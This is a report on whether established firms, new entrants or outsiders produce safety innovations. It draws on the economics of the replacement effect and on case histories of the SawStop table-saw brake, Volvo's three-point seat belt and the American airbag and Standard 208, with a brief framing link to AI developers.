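# Where safety innovations came from: established firms, new entrants and outsiders

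## What counts as a safety innovation, and who is an incumbent

A safety innovation is a product, component or method whose main purpose is to reduce harm. Examples include the seat belt and a routine for finding faults in the design of a chemical plant. Some people expect such innovations to come from an industry's established firms, which have money for research, records of past accidents and the most to lose from another accident. Others expect them to come from newcomers, which have no existing products to protect.

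The disagreement bears on artificial intelligence, where the question is whether progress in safety depends on frontier developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) or on their challengers. Nine cases from cars, aviation equipment, chemicals, software security and medical devices offer evidence, provided that "innovation" and "incumbent" mean the same thing in each.

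### Invention, first sale and diffusion

Economists split technical change into stages. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, define invention as the development of a new technical idea, innovation as its first commercially successful application, and diffusion as its later spread among firms that did not develop it. Stewart (2010), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, traces the division to Joseph Schumpeter and notes that a firm can innovate without inventing anything, by being the first to bring an existing idea to market.

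The middle definition is too narrow for safety. Some safety methods are never sold, because a company uses them in its own plants or volunteers give them away, and some devices make no money until a law requires them. In this report, an innovation therefore dates from its first commercial sale or first working use, whether or not it made a profit.

The stages matter because different people can be responsible for each. Suppose that in 1970 a university physicist builds a switch that cuts the power to an electric heater when it tips over, and publishes the design. Five years later, two engineers found a company and sell the first heater with the switch. The large heater makers ignore it until 1985, when insurers insist on it to reduce fire claims, and by 1988 every large maker fits it. Most of the fires the switch prevents are after 1985. The university, the start-up and the established makers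 all have a fair claim to the safe heater, and the insurers have some claim too. People can argue at length about whether newcomers or established firms are responsible for safety innovations if one side counts first sales and the other counts heaters in people's homes.

### Who is an incumbent

An incumbent is a firm that already made or sold the previous generation of the product when the innovation appeared. This definition follows *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000), which used it to count which firms had introduced radical innovations in consumer and office goods. A firm that takes up the new product without having made or sold the old one is a new entrant. The heater start-up is a new entrant, and so is a large camping-stove company that moves into heaters. The stove company is a diversifying entrant, because it has factories, cash and a brand but no existing heater sales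 to protect.

Two other kinds of participant do not compete with the makers of the finished product. A supplier, such as a switch manufacturer, sells them components. An outsider, such as the physicist, a government laboratory or a volunteer project, takes no part in the market.

Incumbency does not depend on size. A family workshop that has made heaters for thirty years is an incumbent, while the camping-stove giant is not. Big firms tend to be old, so size and incumbency are easy to confuse, but they suggest different explanations for reluctance to innovate. Chandy and Tellis attribute the reluctance of large firms to bureaucracy, since more staff means more layers and more rules. They attribute the reluctance of incumbents to income from the existing product, a habit of ignoring whatever does not serve current customers, and routines that suit the current technology. They also list knowledge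 of the customers, the customers' trust and better access to distributors as advantages of incumbents.

Diversifying entrants cause classification problems more often than any other category. Methe, Swaminathan and Mitchell (1996), in *The Underemphasized Role of Established Firms*, found that established firms were often the source of major innovations in telecommunications and medicine, but they counted diversifying entrants as established firms along with incumbents. Part of their finding could therefore support the view that safety innovations come from firms with no old product to protect.

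Incumbency can also change over time. Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, worked out in 1999 how to stop a table saw's blade when it touches a finger. According to Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013), a weak current runs through the blade, a hand absorbs part of it, and a spring then jams an aluminium wedge into the teeth within a few thousandths of a second. Gass was an outsider, and he tried to license the device to the big toolmakers. When none would take it, he and his partners raised $3 million and in 2004 began selling their own saws under the name SawStop, which made them a new entrant. In a statement that appears in ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker alleges that by 2009 the positions had reversed, with three established makers asking for licences and SawStop refusing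 for fear of losing sales of its own saws. This is a competitor's allegation, but it describes what one would expect of a firm that now had a product to protect.

### The replacement effect

The theoretical case for newcomers goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared the value of a cheaper production method to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. A monopolist whose profit rises from P to P′ gains only the difference, P′ − P. The inventor had no earlier profit to lose and, if the saving is large enough, earns P′ in royalties. With a smaller saving the inventor earns less, because licensees can go back to the old method. Arrow showed that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist would, since a monopolist sells fewer units than a competitive industry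 and so saves on fewer units. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, credits Jean Tirole with the name "replacement effect" for the way an incumbent gains less from a new product because it displaces the incumbent's own sales.

Suppose the old heater earns its maker 100, a model with the switch would earn 120, and developing the new model costs 50. Whoever develops it holds the patent, and buyers prefer it to the old one. The incumbent would spend 50 to gain only 20, so it declines, while an entrant would gain 120 for the same spending and goes ahead. This result doesn't depend on the incumbent's engineers or morals, but it does depend on the assumptions, and changing any one of several would reverse it.

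| Who decides, and under what conditions | Earns without the safer heater | Earns with it | Gain | Worth 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, market secure | 100 | 120 | 20 | No |
| New entrant | 0 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| Incumbent, after a ban on the old heater | 0 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| Incumbent, rival certain to take the market otherwise | 0 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| Incumbent, able to sell both heaters to different buyers | 100 | 160 | 60 | Yes |

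The ban is a mandate, a law or rule that requires a safety feature or forbids a hazardous product. A mandate is technology-forcing if existing technology cannot meet it, or can meet it only at high cost. A ban leaves the incumbent and the entrant with the same 120 to gain, so the incumbent no longer has a reason to hold back. The outcome then depends on who has the better factories, skills and customers.

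A rival has much the same effect, even if it isn't certain to succeed. If the incumbent puts the chance of losing its whole market at p, the safer heater is worth 20 + 100p to it, which exceeds 50 once p exceeds 30 percent. An incumbent that takes its challengers lightly and puts p below 30 percent will do nothing, which is the right choice by this calculation.

Economists disagree about how far this threat goes. Gilbert's 1982 model with David Newbery treats the patent as a prize for whoever spends most. Suppose the entrant wins it, but some buyers stay with the old heater and competition pushes prices down, so that the entrant earns 70 and the incumbent 20. Then winning is worth 70 to the entrant and 100 to the incumbent (120 less 20), so the incumbent outbids it. Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 with a model in which spending buys only a chance of discovery, and the incumbent invests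 less than the challenger whenever the new product would drive out the old one entirely, since each year without a discovery is another year of the old profits. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* concludes instead that the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider if anyone may enter the race and the incumbent can commit itself to a research budget beforehand.

The last row of the table covers new products, whereas Arrow analysed cheaper production processes. A firm with two heaters can sell the better one to people who will pay for it and the plain one to everyone else, and *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can then reverse.

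*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measures how much incumbents are held back by the fear of displacing their own sales and pushed forward by the wish to get in ahead of entrants. It models the hard disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998, when new entrants adopted new drive formats more readily than incumbents did. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) explains the test. Igami first split each incumbent in the model into one firm that kept the old 5.25-inch drives and another that was free to make 3.5-inch drives, so that neither had to worry about displacing its own sales. The gap between incumbents and entrants shrank by 57 percent. When Igami instead removed the incumbents' wish to get in ahead of entrants, 38 percent fewer of them ended up in the new format. Both forces mattered, but the fear of displacing their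 own sales was stronger, even though incumbents could adopt the new format at lower cost. There are reasons to think the balance is different for safety devices.

### Why safety differs from other qualities

Buyers can see that a disk drive is smaller, but they mostly cannot see that a heater is less likely to start a fire, and they may not be looking. Adler (2017), a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, argued in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* that most people assume the things they buy are safe and underestimate risks they believe they can control. Gass recalled hearing from a toolmaker's executive that the marketing staff thought "safety doesn't sell".

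This weakens the entrant's position as well as the incumbent's, which the simple version of the replacement effect leaves out. The entrant gains 120 only if buyers abandon the old heater for the new one. If buyers cannot tell the difference, the entrant may gain almost nothing. SawStop sold about 40,000 saws in roughly its first nine years, in an American market of about 500,000 saws a year.

Product accidents can also harm people who did not choose the product, such as a neighbour whose flat catches fire from someone else's heater. Adler estimated that table saw injuries cost $4.06 billion a year, of which about $1 billion fell on society at large through insurance premiums, unemployment insurance and taxes. Sellers cannot charge for the benefit to people who are not their customers, so safety features earn too little, whether an established firm or a new entrant sells them.

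Product liability law, which lets injured people sue manufacturers, can also discourage incumbents, because a safer model can make earlier ones look defective in court. Gallagher (1994), in *Advances in safety technology*, wrote that manufacturers who improve a product's safety often fear wider liability for products without the improvement. In the heater example, if launching the new model brings 30 in claims over old ones, the incumbent ends up with 90 instead of 100, so it would decline even if development were free. The entrant has sold no old heaters, so it faces no such claims. Selling both models, which solved the incumbent's problem in the table, is now the riskiest option, because plaintiffs can compare the two in the firm's own catalogue. Arnold (2004), in *Table Saw Technology Aims to Save Fingers*, reported that the big saw makers feared lawsuits if they fitted the brake to only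 some models.

Table saws are an unusual case because the makers' fear of liability is documented. A Bosch memo of April 2002, quoted by Salon, warned that a technology able to nearly eliminate amputations would create "a new and significant liability concern". The product liability committee of the makers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute, recorded that its members' exposure had already risen because SawStop had appeared at a trade fair. Holding back a safety technology therefore protects an incumbent only while everybody else holds back too. In 2001 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced that its staff were asking for a revision of the industry's safety standard, now that the technology was available. Adler later stated the principle that a reasonable risk becomes unreasonable once a safer design exists.

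By 2013, about 150 injured users had sued the makers for not adopting the available technology. One of them, Carlos Osorio, won $1.5 million from Ryobi in 2010 even though he admitted working without the blade guard, which would once have lost him the case. Two other suits had reached trial; Ryobi won one, and the other was settled after a hung jury.

It is less clear how much the fear of liability contributed to the original refusals. In the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, the established makers blame the price, a royalty of 8 percent on the retail value of every saw with the device. According to Salon, the draft contract with Ryobi set the royalty at 3 percent of the wholesale cost, rising to 8 percent only if the technology spread widely. The memo and the minutes show that the fear existed, but not that the makers would still have refused at a lower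 royalty.

The best counterargument, in favor of incumbents, is that a firm with many products in use pays for many accidents, through claims and lost customers. If fires from the old heater were going to cost its maker 40, the old model would be worth only 60, the safer one would add another 60, and the incumbent would invest. The benefit also grows with sales, since a feature that saves one dollar in claims per heater saves a million dollars for a firm that sells a million. But this incentive exists only to the extent that accidents cost the maker money. For decades, table saw accidents cost manufacturers little because people assumed that anyone who lost a finger had been careless. An incumbent's stake in safety therefore depends partly on law and custom, and can change even if the product does not.

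### Four questions for each case

Each innovation raises four separate questions: who invented the device or method, who first sold or used it, who made it universal, and what pushed them. A firm counts as an incumbent, a new entrant or an outsider according to what it was selling when the innovation appeared, regardless of what it became later. "Universal" means that most of the industry had adopted the innovation. The push may come from a mandate, a lawsuit, a customer, a rival, an accident or somebody's conviction, and it can differ from one stage to the next.

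An outsider invented the table saw blade brake and first sold it through a new entrant, SawStop. As of 2013 the brake was not universal, although lawsuits and a petition for a federal rule were adding pressure to make it so. By 2009, five established makers had formed a joint venture and developed their own system, which they judged superior to SawStop's. In 2013 none of their saws had it, so it was an invention but not yet an innovation.

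## The three-point seat belt

The three-point seat belt has one strap across the chest and another across the hips, and attaches to the car at three points. Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, made it standard equipment in 1959. Volvo had built cars since 1927 and already sold a simpler belt, so the case supports the view that safety innovations come from established firms. But Volvo drew on the work of outsiders, and its rivals were slow to adopt the belt until governments intervened.

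### Belts before 1959

Gustave-Désiré Leveau patented a car harness with lap and chest straps in France in 1903. Nils Bohlin, the engineer who designed Volvo's belt, reviewed the belt's history in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (1977). He called Leveau's harness "quite modern" and concluded that there was nothing new under the sun.

American carmakers sold belts before Volvo did. According to a timeline by the magazine Consumer Reports, Nash offered the first factory-installed lap belts in 1949-50, and Ford and Chrysler followed in 1955-56. Ford offered belts as one of the safety options for its 1956 cars, along with dashboard padding. Both Ford and Chrysler also gave grants to Automotive Crash Injury Research, a project that collected accident reports from police and doctors in a dozen states, according to the acknowledgements in its *Preliminary Report on Automobile Side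 Window Glass*. The big manufacturers therefore gave the problem some attention, but they left buyers to decide whether to have belts. When Consumer Reports tested lap belts in 1956, many failed basic safety and durability tests.

Even a strong lap belt holds only the hips, so the upper body folds forward over it. In 1951, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven applied for an American patent on a belt that also held the shoulder. *Patent of the Day*, a note by the law firm Suiter Swantz IP, dates the grant to 1955 and quotes the inventors' list of other uses, which included dentists' chairs and operating tables. No carmaker made their belt standard equipment.

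Volvo's belt descends more directly from work at the Swedish State Power Board, a public body worried about injuries in its own vehicles. Bohlin (1981), in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, credits two of the Board's staff, Odelgard and Weman, with the pioneering work. They began in 1956 and rejected the full harness that pilots wore because they wanted a single simple strap. By 1957 they had settled on a diagonal belt that ran from above one shoulder to the opposite hip. Volvo offered it as an accessory that year and made it standard on its sports models in 1958. The diagonal belt remained the most common type in Sweden and Europe until the mid-1960s.

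### What Bohlin's geometry did

Volvo's accident investigators soon found that the diagonal belt did not reliably keep people in the car when a door burst open. It also left the hips unrestrained, so a wearer could slide forward under the strap, which engineers call submarining. Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, had a personal reason to want a better belt as well. According to Volvo Cars' 2009 press release *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a relative of his had died in a crash partly because of the two-point belt's shortcomings.

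In 1958 Engellau hired Bohlin from the aircraft maker Saab, where Bohlin had been responsible since 1955 for ejection seats and other safety equipment for pilots. Ejection and a car crash both change the body's speed violently, so the straps must press on parts of the body that can take the load. But motorists will not put up with the complicated harnesses that pilots accept. Bohlin considered an effective belt pointless if nobody would wear it, so he wanted one that people could fasten with one hand.

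Bohlin explained in his patent, *Safety belt*, that existing belts combining a chest strap and a hip strap passed much of the load to the back of the seat and pressed down on the spine. Even at low speeds the force could bend the backrest forward or tear the seat from its fastenings. Bohlin's belt was anchored to the car instead of the seat, with one mounting on the car's body, behind the shoulder and about level with it, and one on the floor at each side of the seat. A continuous strap ran from the shoulder mounting across the chest, through a loop at the inner floor mounting, and back across the hips to the outer one. The strap could slide through the loop, so a single adjustment tightened both parts.

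Earlier three-point belts also held both chest and hips, and Bohlin's main improvement was the position of the buckle. In the older layout, which engineers call the Y-type and Volvo associates with Griswold, the chest and lap straps met near the stomach, at a buckle on its own short strap. In a crash the chest strap could pull this junction upwards and drag the lap strap off the hip bones and into the abdomen. Bohlin put the junction below the hip joint and fixed it to the car's structure, so the straps formed a V pointing at the floor and the lap strap stayed on the pelvis. Several researchers reported frequent and serious abdominal injuries from three-point belts, and Bohlin attributed all of them to the Y-type. He estimated in 1981 that Volvo had investigated about 50,000 accidents, half of them with belted occupants, and had found almost no such injuries. These were the company's own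 records, but they are consistent with the mechanics of the two layouts.

The three-point belt was a fairly small step, and others were close to making it. Saab had tried an experimental three-point harness for racing in 1956. The Swedish belt maker later known as Klippan applied for a patent on a Y-type belt in 1957.

### Why Volvo moved first

Sweden was an unusually good market for seat belts. In April 1958 the National Road Board issued rules for testing belts, and by August it had approved four, including Volvo's diagonal one. Swedish buyers could use these approvals to judge a belt, which was harder for buyers elsewhere. Newspapers, television and motoring organisations also took up the subject. By 1962 the board estimated that more than 60 percent of cars in Sweden had some kind of belt in the front seats. Volvo introduced its new belt in Scandinavia and did not make it standard in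 the United States until 1963.

Management also mattered. Bohlin wrote that Engellau had promoted the work out of personal conviction, and Volvo was fitting anchor points for belts in its car bodies within about a year of Engellau's arrival in 1956. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* also quotes a 1936 sales handbook that made safety the basic principle of construction. This evidence is weaker because it comes from the company's account of its own culture, and safety has since become its selling point.

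The economics were also much more favorable than in the heater example. The belt was made of webbing and a few metal fittings, which added little to the price of a car, and Volvo's bodies already had mountings for the diagonal belt. The replacement effect hardly applied, because the new belt displaced no profitable old product and Volvo lost only the sales of its own diagonal belts.

Independent firms sold belts for owners to add to their cars, but a newcomer would have had a harder time with Bohlin's layout because it needed strong mountings in the right places, which the carmaker controlled. Bohlin complained that several belt manufacturers kept the Y-type because it was simpler to install and easier to market. A product's manufacturer has an advantage when a safety device depends on the design of the whole product.

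### Did Volvo give the patent away?

Volvo applied for a patent on the three-point seat belt in Sweden on 29 August 1958, and the United States granted patent number 3,043,625, with Volvo as the owner, on 10 July 1962. Volvo is popularly said to have given the patent to the world, but the terms on which others could use it are much less clear than its ownership.

Volvo Cars states that it made the patent available to all carmakers immediately, and Volvo Group describes a gift "without payment or claims". *Nils Bohlin*, a profile from Lemelson-MIT, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that celebrates inventors, places the decision around 1963. None of the three sources quotes a licence, cites an announcement or names a company that accepted the offer. Bohlin's own histories of 1977 and 1981 attribute the spread of his design to regulation and accident experience, and do not mention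 a free patent. This evidence is equally consistent with Volvo formally opening its patent and with Volvo never enforcing it.

Free use of Volvo's patent on Nils Bohlin's belt was probably worth less to rivals in the 1960s than the legend implies. The patent covered a belt whose chest and hip straps formed one continuous sling, so rivals could instead use separate lap and shoulder belts or develop variations. Ford applied for a patent on its own safety harness in 1964, and the granted patent cites Bohlin's. Free use would have mattered most between 1973, when the United States began to require the combined belt, and 1979, when the American patent's 17-year term ended.

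Most carmakers took years to adopt the three-point seat belt, although there is no record of a royalty on it. Licence fees therefore cannot fully explain this kind of reluctance, even though established table-saw makers blamed the royalty when they refused to adopt the blade brake.

### The study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo also contributed evidence on how well the belt worked. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) compared belted and unbelted people in crashes that involved mainly two car models. The study covered 37,511 front-seat occupants, of whom about 26 percent wore their belts. Unbelted people died in crashes at all speeds, while no belted person died in a crash below 60 miles per hour.

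Volvo could gather so many cases because it insured every new car against accident damage for five years. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973) describes how each investigation began when the owner brought the damaged car to a Volvo dealer for repair. The sample therefore included many minor crashes that police or hospital records would have missed. A new entrant with no cars on the road could not have assembled this sample.

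The size of the benefit depends on the speed and on which injuries are counted. The study's abstract gives a reduction of 0 to 90 percent. *Value of Belts* (1968), a summary in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gives the lower figure as 40 percent, which is more consistent with Bohlin's later recollection of more than 50 percent at lower speeds and about 50 percent at higher ones.

According to the newspaper, 51 people died, of whom 3 wore belts, and 496 were seriously injured, of whom 73 wore belts. With 26 percent of occupants wearing belts, these counts imply that roughly 1 in 3,300 belted occupants died, against 1 in 580 unbelted ones. The rate was about 80 percent lower for belted occupants, but that figure rests on three deaths. If belted occupants had died at the same rate as the others, about 17 of them would have died, so the belts saved some 14 lives in the sample. According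 to Lemelson-MIT's profile, the report claimed that the belt had already saved thousands of lives.

In its review *Lap belts and three-point belts* (1975), the Dutch road safety institute SWOV found an effect of similar size in the Volvo data but thought that the absence of deaths below 60 miles per hour was most probably due to chance. A heavy truck that hits a car from the side can kill a belted person at low speed, and the sample happened to contain no such crash.

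The study has other weaknesses. The investigators worked for Volvo, which sold the belt. Bohlin later acknowledged that customers may have left out bruises and scratches when Volvo's staff interviewed them. People also chose whether to buckle up, and older occupants did so more often, so belted and unbelted occupants differed in other ways too. Sorting crashes by speed removes only some of this problem.

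Volvo's later studies were less favorable to the belt. In 1,505 accidents from 1971-72, Asberg and colleagues found that 17.4 percent of belted drivers and 25.5 percent of unbelted ones were injured, a reduction of 32 percent. These accidents were more severe on average, and the investigators recorded even trivial injuries. In about 5,000 cases from 1974-76, belts reduced all injuries by 24 percent but serious and fatal ones by 68 percent, because they more often made a serious injury minor than prevented injury altogether.

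The 1967 data could not show that Bohlin's belt was better than a lap belt, because almost every car in the sample had the same belt. SWOV had Dutch data on both types. Among front-seat occupants, 20 of 440 lap-belt wearers (4.5 percent) and 25 of 620 three-point wearers (4.0 percent) suffered severe or worse injuries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bohlin objected that the Dutch three-point group mixed good designs with bad ones and that there were too few severe injuries for a fair comparison. Both objections are reasonable, but they leave mechanical reasoning and Volvo's own files as the main evidence that his layout was better.

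### From fitting belts to wearing them

Regulators still paid attention to the study. American safety standards that took effect in 1968 required lap belts for every seat, and shoulder belts where crash tests showed a need for them. Bohlin believed that his figures were decisive in keeping the shoulder-belt requirement, and also when Australian governments considered compulsory wearing in 1969-70. He was not a neutral witness, but he qualified the claim with "as far as I understand".

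Volvo invented the modern three-point belt and sold it first, and governments later made it standard. Sweden banned the Y-type from approved belts in 1966 and required three-point belts in the front seats from the 1969 model year, ten years after Volvo had fitted them. The United States required shoulder belts in the outer front seats in 1972. In 1973 it required the combined three-point belt, because few people wore the separate lap and shoulder belts.

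In the mid-1960s, seat belt use in Volvos in Sweden was 25 to 30 percent. Volvo tried to raise it by changing the design of its cars. Retractors, which reel in the slack, increased use by about a quarter, and a "fasten seat belt" reminder increased it by more than 60 percent. By 1974, about 70 percent of front-seat occupants in its newest models wore belts voluntarily. In a 1978 American survey, 44.6 percent of Volvo drivers wore belts, compared with 18.5 percent of motorists generally. Some of that difference must be due to the kind of people who bought Volvos.

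Laws did more to increase belt use. Sweden made wearing belts compulsory in January 1975, and use in Volvos rose to about 95 percent. West Germany passed a similar law in 1976 without a penalty, and many drivers ignored it. After the government introduced a fine of 40 marks in August 1984, use rose from around 60 percent to over 90, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA). In the United States, only 14 percent of people wore belts in 1984, the year New York passed the first state law. Another 28 states followed within three years, and use reached 58 percent by 1994 and 88.5 percent by 2015. The long period of low use also contributed to an American dispute over restraints that work without any action by the occupant.

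Volvo estimates that the three-point belt has saved one million lives worldwide. When the risk researcher John Adams asked for the method and data behind this figure, the company replied that it could offer no further information (Adams 2009, *Seat belts*). NHTSA, the American road safety agency, does publish the method behind its figures. Its *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades* estimates that all vehicle safety technologies together saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012. Consumer Reports, citing NHTSA, attributes more than 300,000 American lives saved since 1960 to seat belts of all kinds, including about 15,000 in 2016.

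## The airbag

Airbags protect people without requiring them to do anything, which appealed to American regulators in the late 1960s, when most motorists didn't wear seat belts. Outsiders conceived the device in the early 1950s, and suppliers later solved much of the engineering, largely with carmakers' money. General Motors (GM), then the world's largest carmaker, was the first to sell cars with airbags to the public, but it stopped after three model years. Airbags reached every new American car only in the late 1990s, after a federal law required them.

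### The first patents

In the spring of 1952 John Hetrick, a civilian engineering technician at military bases in Pennsylvania, swerved into a ditch to avoid a rock. He and his wife raised their hands to keep their daughter from hitting the dashboard, and on the way home he wondered whether an object could do the same. He remembered a Navy torpedo whose canvas cover had shot to the ceiling when compressed air escaped into it. According to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, he sketched his idea over two weeks of evenings and spent about $250 on a patent, which he received in 1953.

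In Hetrick's design, a sudden stop threw a spring-loaded weight forward, which opened a valve and released compressed air into bags on the steering wheel, the dashboard and the backs of the front seats. His wife wrote to the Detroit carmakers. Some sent forms, which the couple filled in and returned, but they heard nothing more. An insurance firm tried to order airbags, but Hetrick could not make them, and he never earned anything from the patent. According to The Truth About Cars' *Automotive Archaeology*, the German inventor Walter Linderer patented a similar cushion at about the same time, to be set off by either the driver or a blow to the bumper.

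Soon afterwards, the idea came up within Chrysler. David Hass wrote his 1955 master's thesis at the Chrysler Institute of Engineering on a gas-filled airbag, and the company then assigned him to work on automatic transmissions. In 1964 Eaton, Yale and Towne, a supplier of industrial and car components, hired him to develop airbags.

### Filling a bag in thirty milliseconds

Hetrick's airbag probably would not have worked, because it was too slow. When Ford and GM experimented with inflatable restraints in the late 1950s, their crash tests showed that people begin to leave their seats within 40 milliseconds of first contact and hit the inside of the car at about 90 milliseconds. An airbag system therefore has to detect a crash and fill the bag in a few hundredths of a second, and it must never inflate when the car hits a pothole. Ford's researchers timed the inflation of rubber life rafts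 and were discouraged by the results.

Airbags in the 1990s were triggered only when sensors at the front of the car and in the passenger compartment both registered a severe deceleration, so a single faulty sensor could not set one off. A current then fired a small igniter, which lit a solid propellant, usually sodium azide. The propellant burned to produce nitrogen, and a filter cooled the gas and caught the cinders. A driver's bag of about 65 litres filled in 30 milliseconds. As the driver's body pressed into it, the gas escaped through vents over another 45 milliseconds, so the body slowed gradually instead of bouncing back.

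Eaton did much of the early work. The Truth About Cars traces Eaton's programme to William Carey, an executive who wanted to protect children on school buses and began with a budget of $100,000. The team grew to 100 people. Eaton spent $35 million, and the three big American carmakers and several foreign ones contributed another $100 million, so established carmakers paid for roughly three-quarters of the supplier's research.

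Eaton's system, developed with Ford, stored nitrogen at 3,500 pounds per square inch and released it with a detonator about as powerful as a small rifle cartridge. In crash tests it cut the deceleration of the head and chest by 40 to 50 percent. But the gas needed a pressure vessel, which took up space and added weight. In 1968 researchers at Thiokol, which made solid propellants for rockets, began using them to inflate airbags instead. The Truth About Cars credits John Pietz, a chemist at Talley Defense Systems, with the use of sodium azide. He began work on it the same year, after GM asked for something faster than compressed air. In both accounts, the idea came from a defence contractor that had no restraint business.

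In the late 1960s Allen Breed, an engineer in New Jersey, solved the problem of detecting a crash by adapting mechanisms from military fuzes. In his sensor a magnet holds a steel ball at one end of a smooth tube. A bump is too brief to pull the ball away from the magnet and push it through the air in the tube, but a crash carries it far enough to close a pair of gold-plated contacts. The sensor cost $5 to make. Breed also patented a bag with two layers of fabric, folded so that gas could escape as the occupant pressed against it.

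Breed's company became the leading supplier of crash sensors and earned an estimated $66 million in 1994. Thiokol's successor, Morton, earned $269 million that year and dominated the market for propellants. Eaton had left long before because the market was small and the company feared product-liability suits. The Truth About Cars dates its exit to 1975, while Invention & Technology dates it to 1978.

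### General Motors sells the airbag and drops it

In 1968 Ford and Eaton judged the airbag feasible and planned to offer it on large 1971 Fords and Mercurys, as Ford wanted to be the first to sell it. In 1969 the bag failed to inflate in a demonstration for officials in Washington, and Henry Ford II temporarily cancelled the programme. Late that year Ford's chief body engineer, Stuart Frey, reported that child-sized dummies sitting too close to the bag had suffered the equivalent of fatal injuries, and Ford returned to research.

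GM had advantages that few component suppliers could match. Its AC Electronics division had built the navigation system for the Boeing 747, including instruments that measure acceleration, and had worked on ammunition propellants for the Army. Its president, Edward Cole, was an engineer who strongly supported airbags. GM's own divisions made all the main components of its system, and Invention & Technology says all modern airbags evolved from that system. Suppliers therefore contributed much, but not all, of the airbag's development.

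In June 1970 GM promised the government that airbags would be standard on one million of its 1974 cars, according to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in *Politics Delayed Car Safety*. GM fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas of the 1973 model year for a trial, but from 1974 to 1976 it offered them only as an option on large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs. It had tooled up to make 100,000 airbag cars a year and at first expected to sell 300,000 or more, but it sold 10,321 in three years.

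Price is one possible reason. Buyers paid between about $180 and $315, depending on the model and year, and dealers thought this was too much. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, said that GM's usual method of costing an option would have led to a price of about $100. GM replied that it was already charging far less than the airbags cost to make. Both claims may be true, because the cost of each airbag depended heavily on volume, and an option that few people chose was bound to be expensive. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that NHTSA's contractors later estimated that a driver's airbag for a Ford Tempo would cost the buyer $815 if Ford made 25,000 and $258 if it made 350,000.

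GM blamed weak demand. Retro Report's *The Promise of the Air Bag* shows GM's president, Elliott Estes, telling CBS News in August 1976 that there was no sense in advertising something "that people don't want anyway". Yet a GM study from the period had found that many car buyers considered airbags desirable. People who like an idea in a survey may still decline to pay for it.

Critics replied that many customers never had a real choice. The Wall Street Journal surveyed buyers and GM dealers in 1976 and found that many dealers knew little about the airbag and rarely mentioned it. They often talked interested customers out of it, and some buyers could not find a car that had one. When a congressional subcommittee asked about this, GM answered that it had given dealers a ten-minute film and had run a full-page newspaper advertisement in the 20 largest markets. On the most important part of the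 question, GM had no figures showing how many airbag cars its dealers had in stock.

Some critics accused GM of wanting the airbag to fail, because good sales would have strengthened the case for requiring it in every car. Nader wrote in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?* that Estes later promised airbags in GM's large 1982 cars, then withdrew the promise in the hope of getting rid of the requirement. Invention & Technology calls the charge that GM discouraged sales bizarre, since the company had spent so much on engineering the airbag.

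Delays to the federal airbag requirement could explain GM's withdrawal without any sabotage. GM made its large promise in 1970, when a requirement seemed close, and Cole's engineers built a factory line to meet it. The requirement was then delayed year after year, Cole retired in 1974, and GM stopped in 1976, the year the government suspended the requirement. Abeles and colleagues also hold the regulators partly responsible, because without a firm rule GM lost the volume that would have made airbags cheap. They add that GM gave up quickly and never put its full marketing power behind the option.

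GM's difficulty was that it bore the cost of going first while its rivals could wait. The replacement effect explains little here, because the airbag displaced no profitable GM product.

### Standard 208

The rule was Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, which at first required only seat belts. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court's later opinion on the rule, White (1983) counted about 60 official notices over the rule's history. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed to require "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. It added them to the standard in 1970, and in 1972 it set a deadline of August 1975 for full protection in the front seats. No other technology could meet the rule at the time, so in effect it required airbags.

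Carmakers opposed it in the courts and at the White House. Nader dates the long delay from a 1971 meeting at which Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, asked President Nixon for relief. The carmakers' lawsuit failed in 1972, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could require technology that was not yet fully developed. This made Standard 208 an early example of a technology-forcing rule. But Ford had also proposed a cheaper alternative, an interlock that stopped the car from starting until people buckled their seat belts. Most carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and within the year Congress barred the agency from requiring it.

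Federal policy on airbags then changed with each administration. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement, because he expected the public to resist them. He proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial in 1977 and ordered passive restraints for large cars from the 1982 model year and for all cars by 1984. In 1981, under President Reagan, the agency cancelled the rule.

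NHTSA said it rescinded the rule because of the technology carmakers had chosen. The rule allowed either airbags or automatic belts, which ran from the door and wrapped around the occupant as the door closed. In 1977 officials had expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and most of these belts could easily be detached permanently. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

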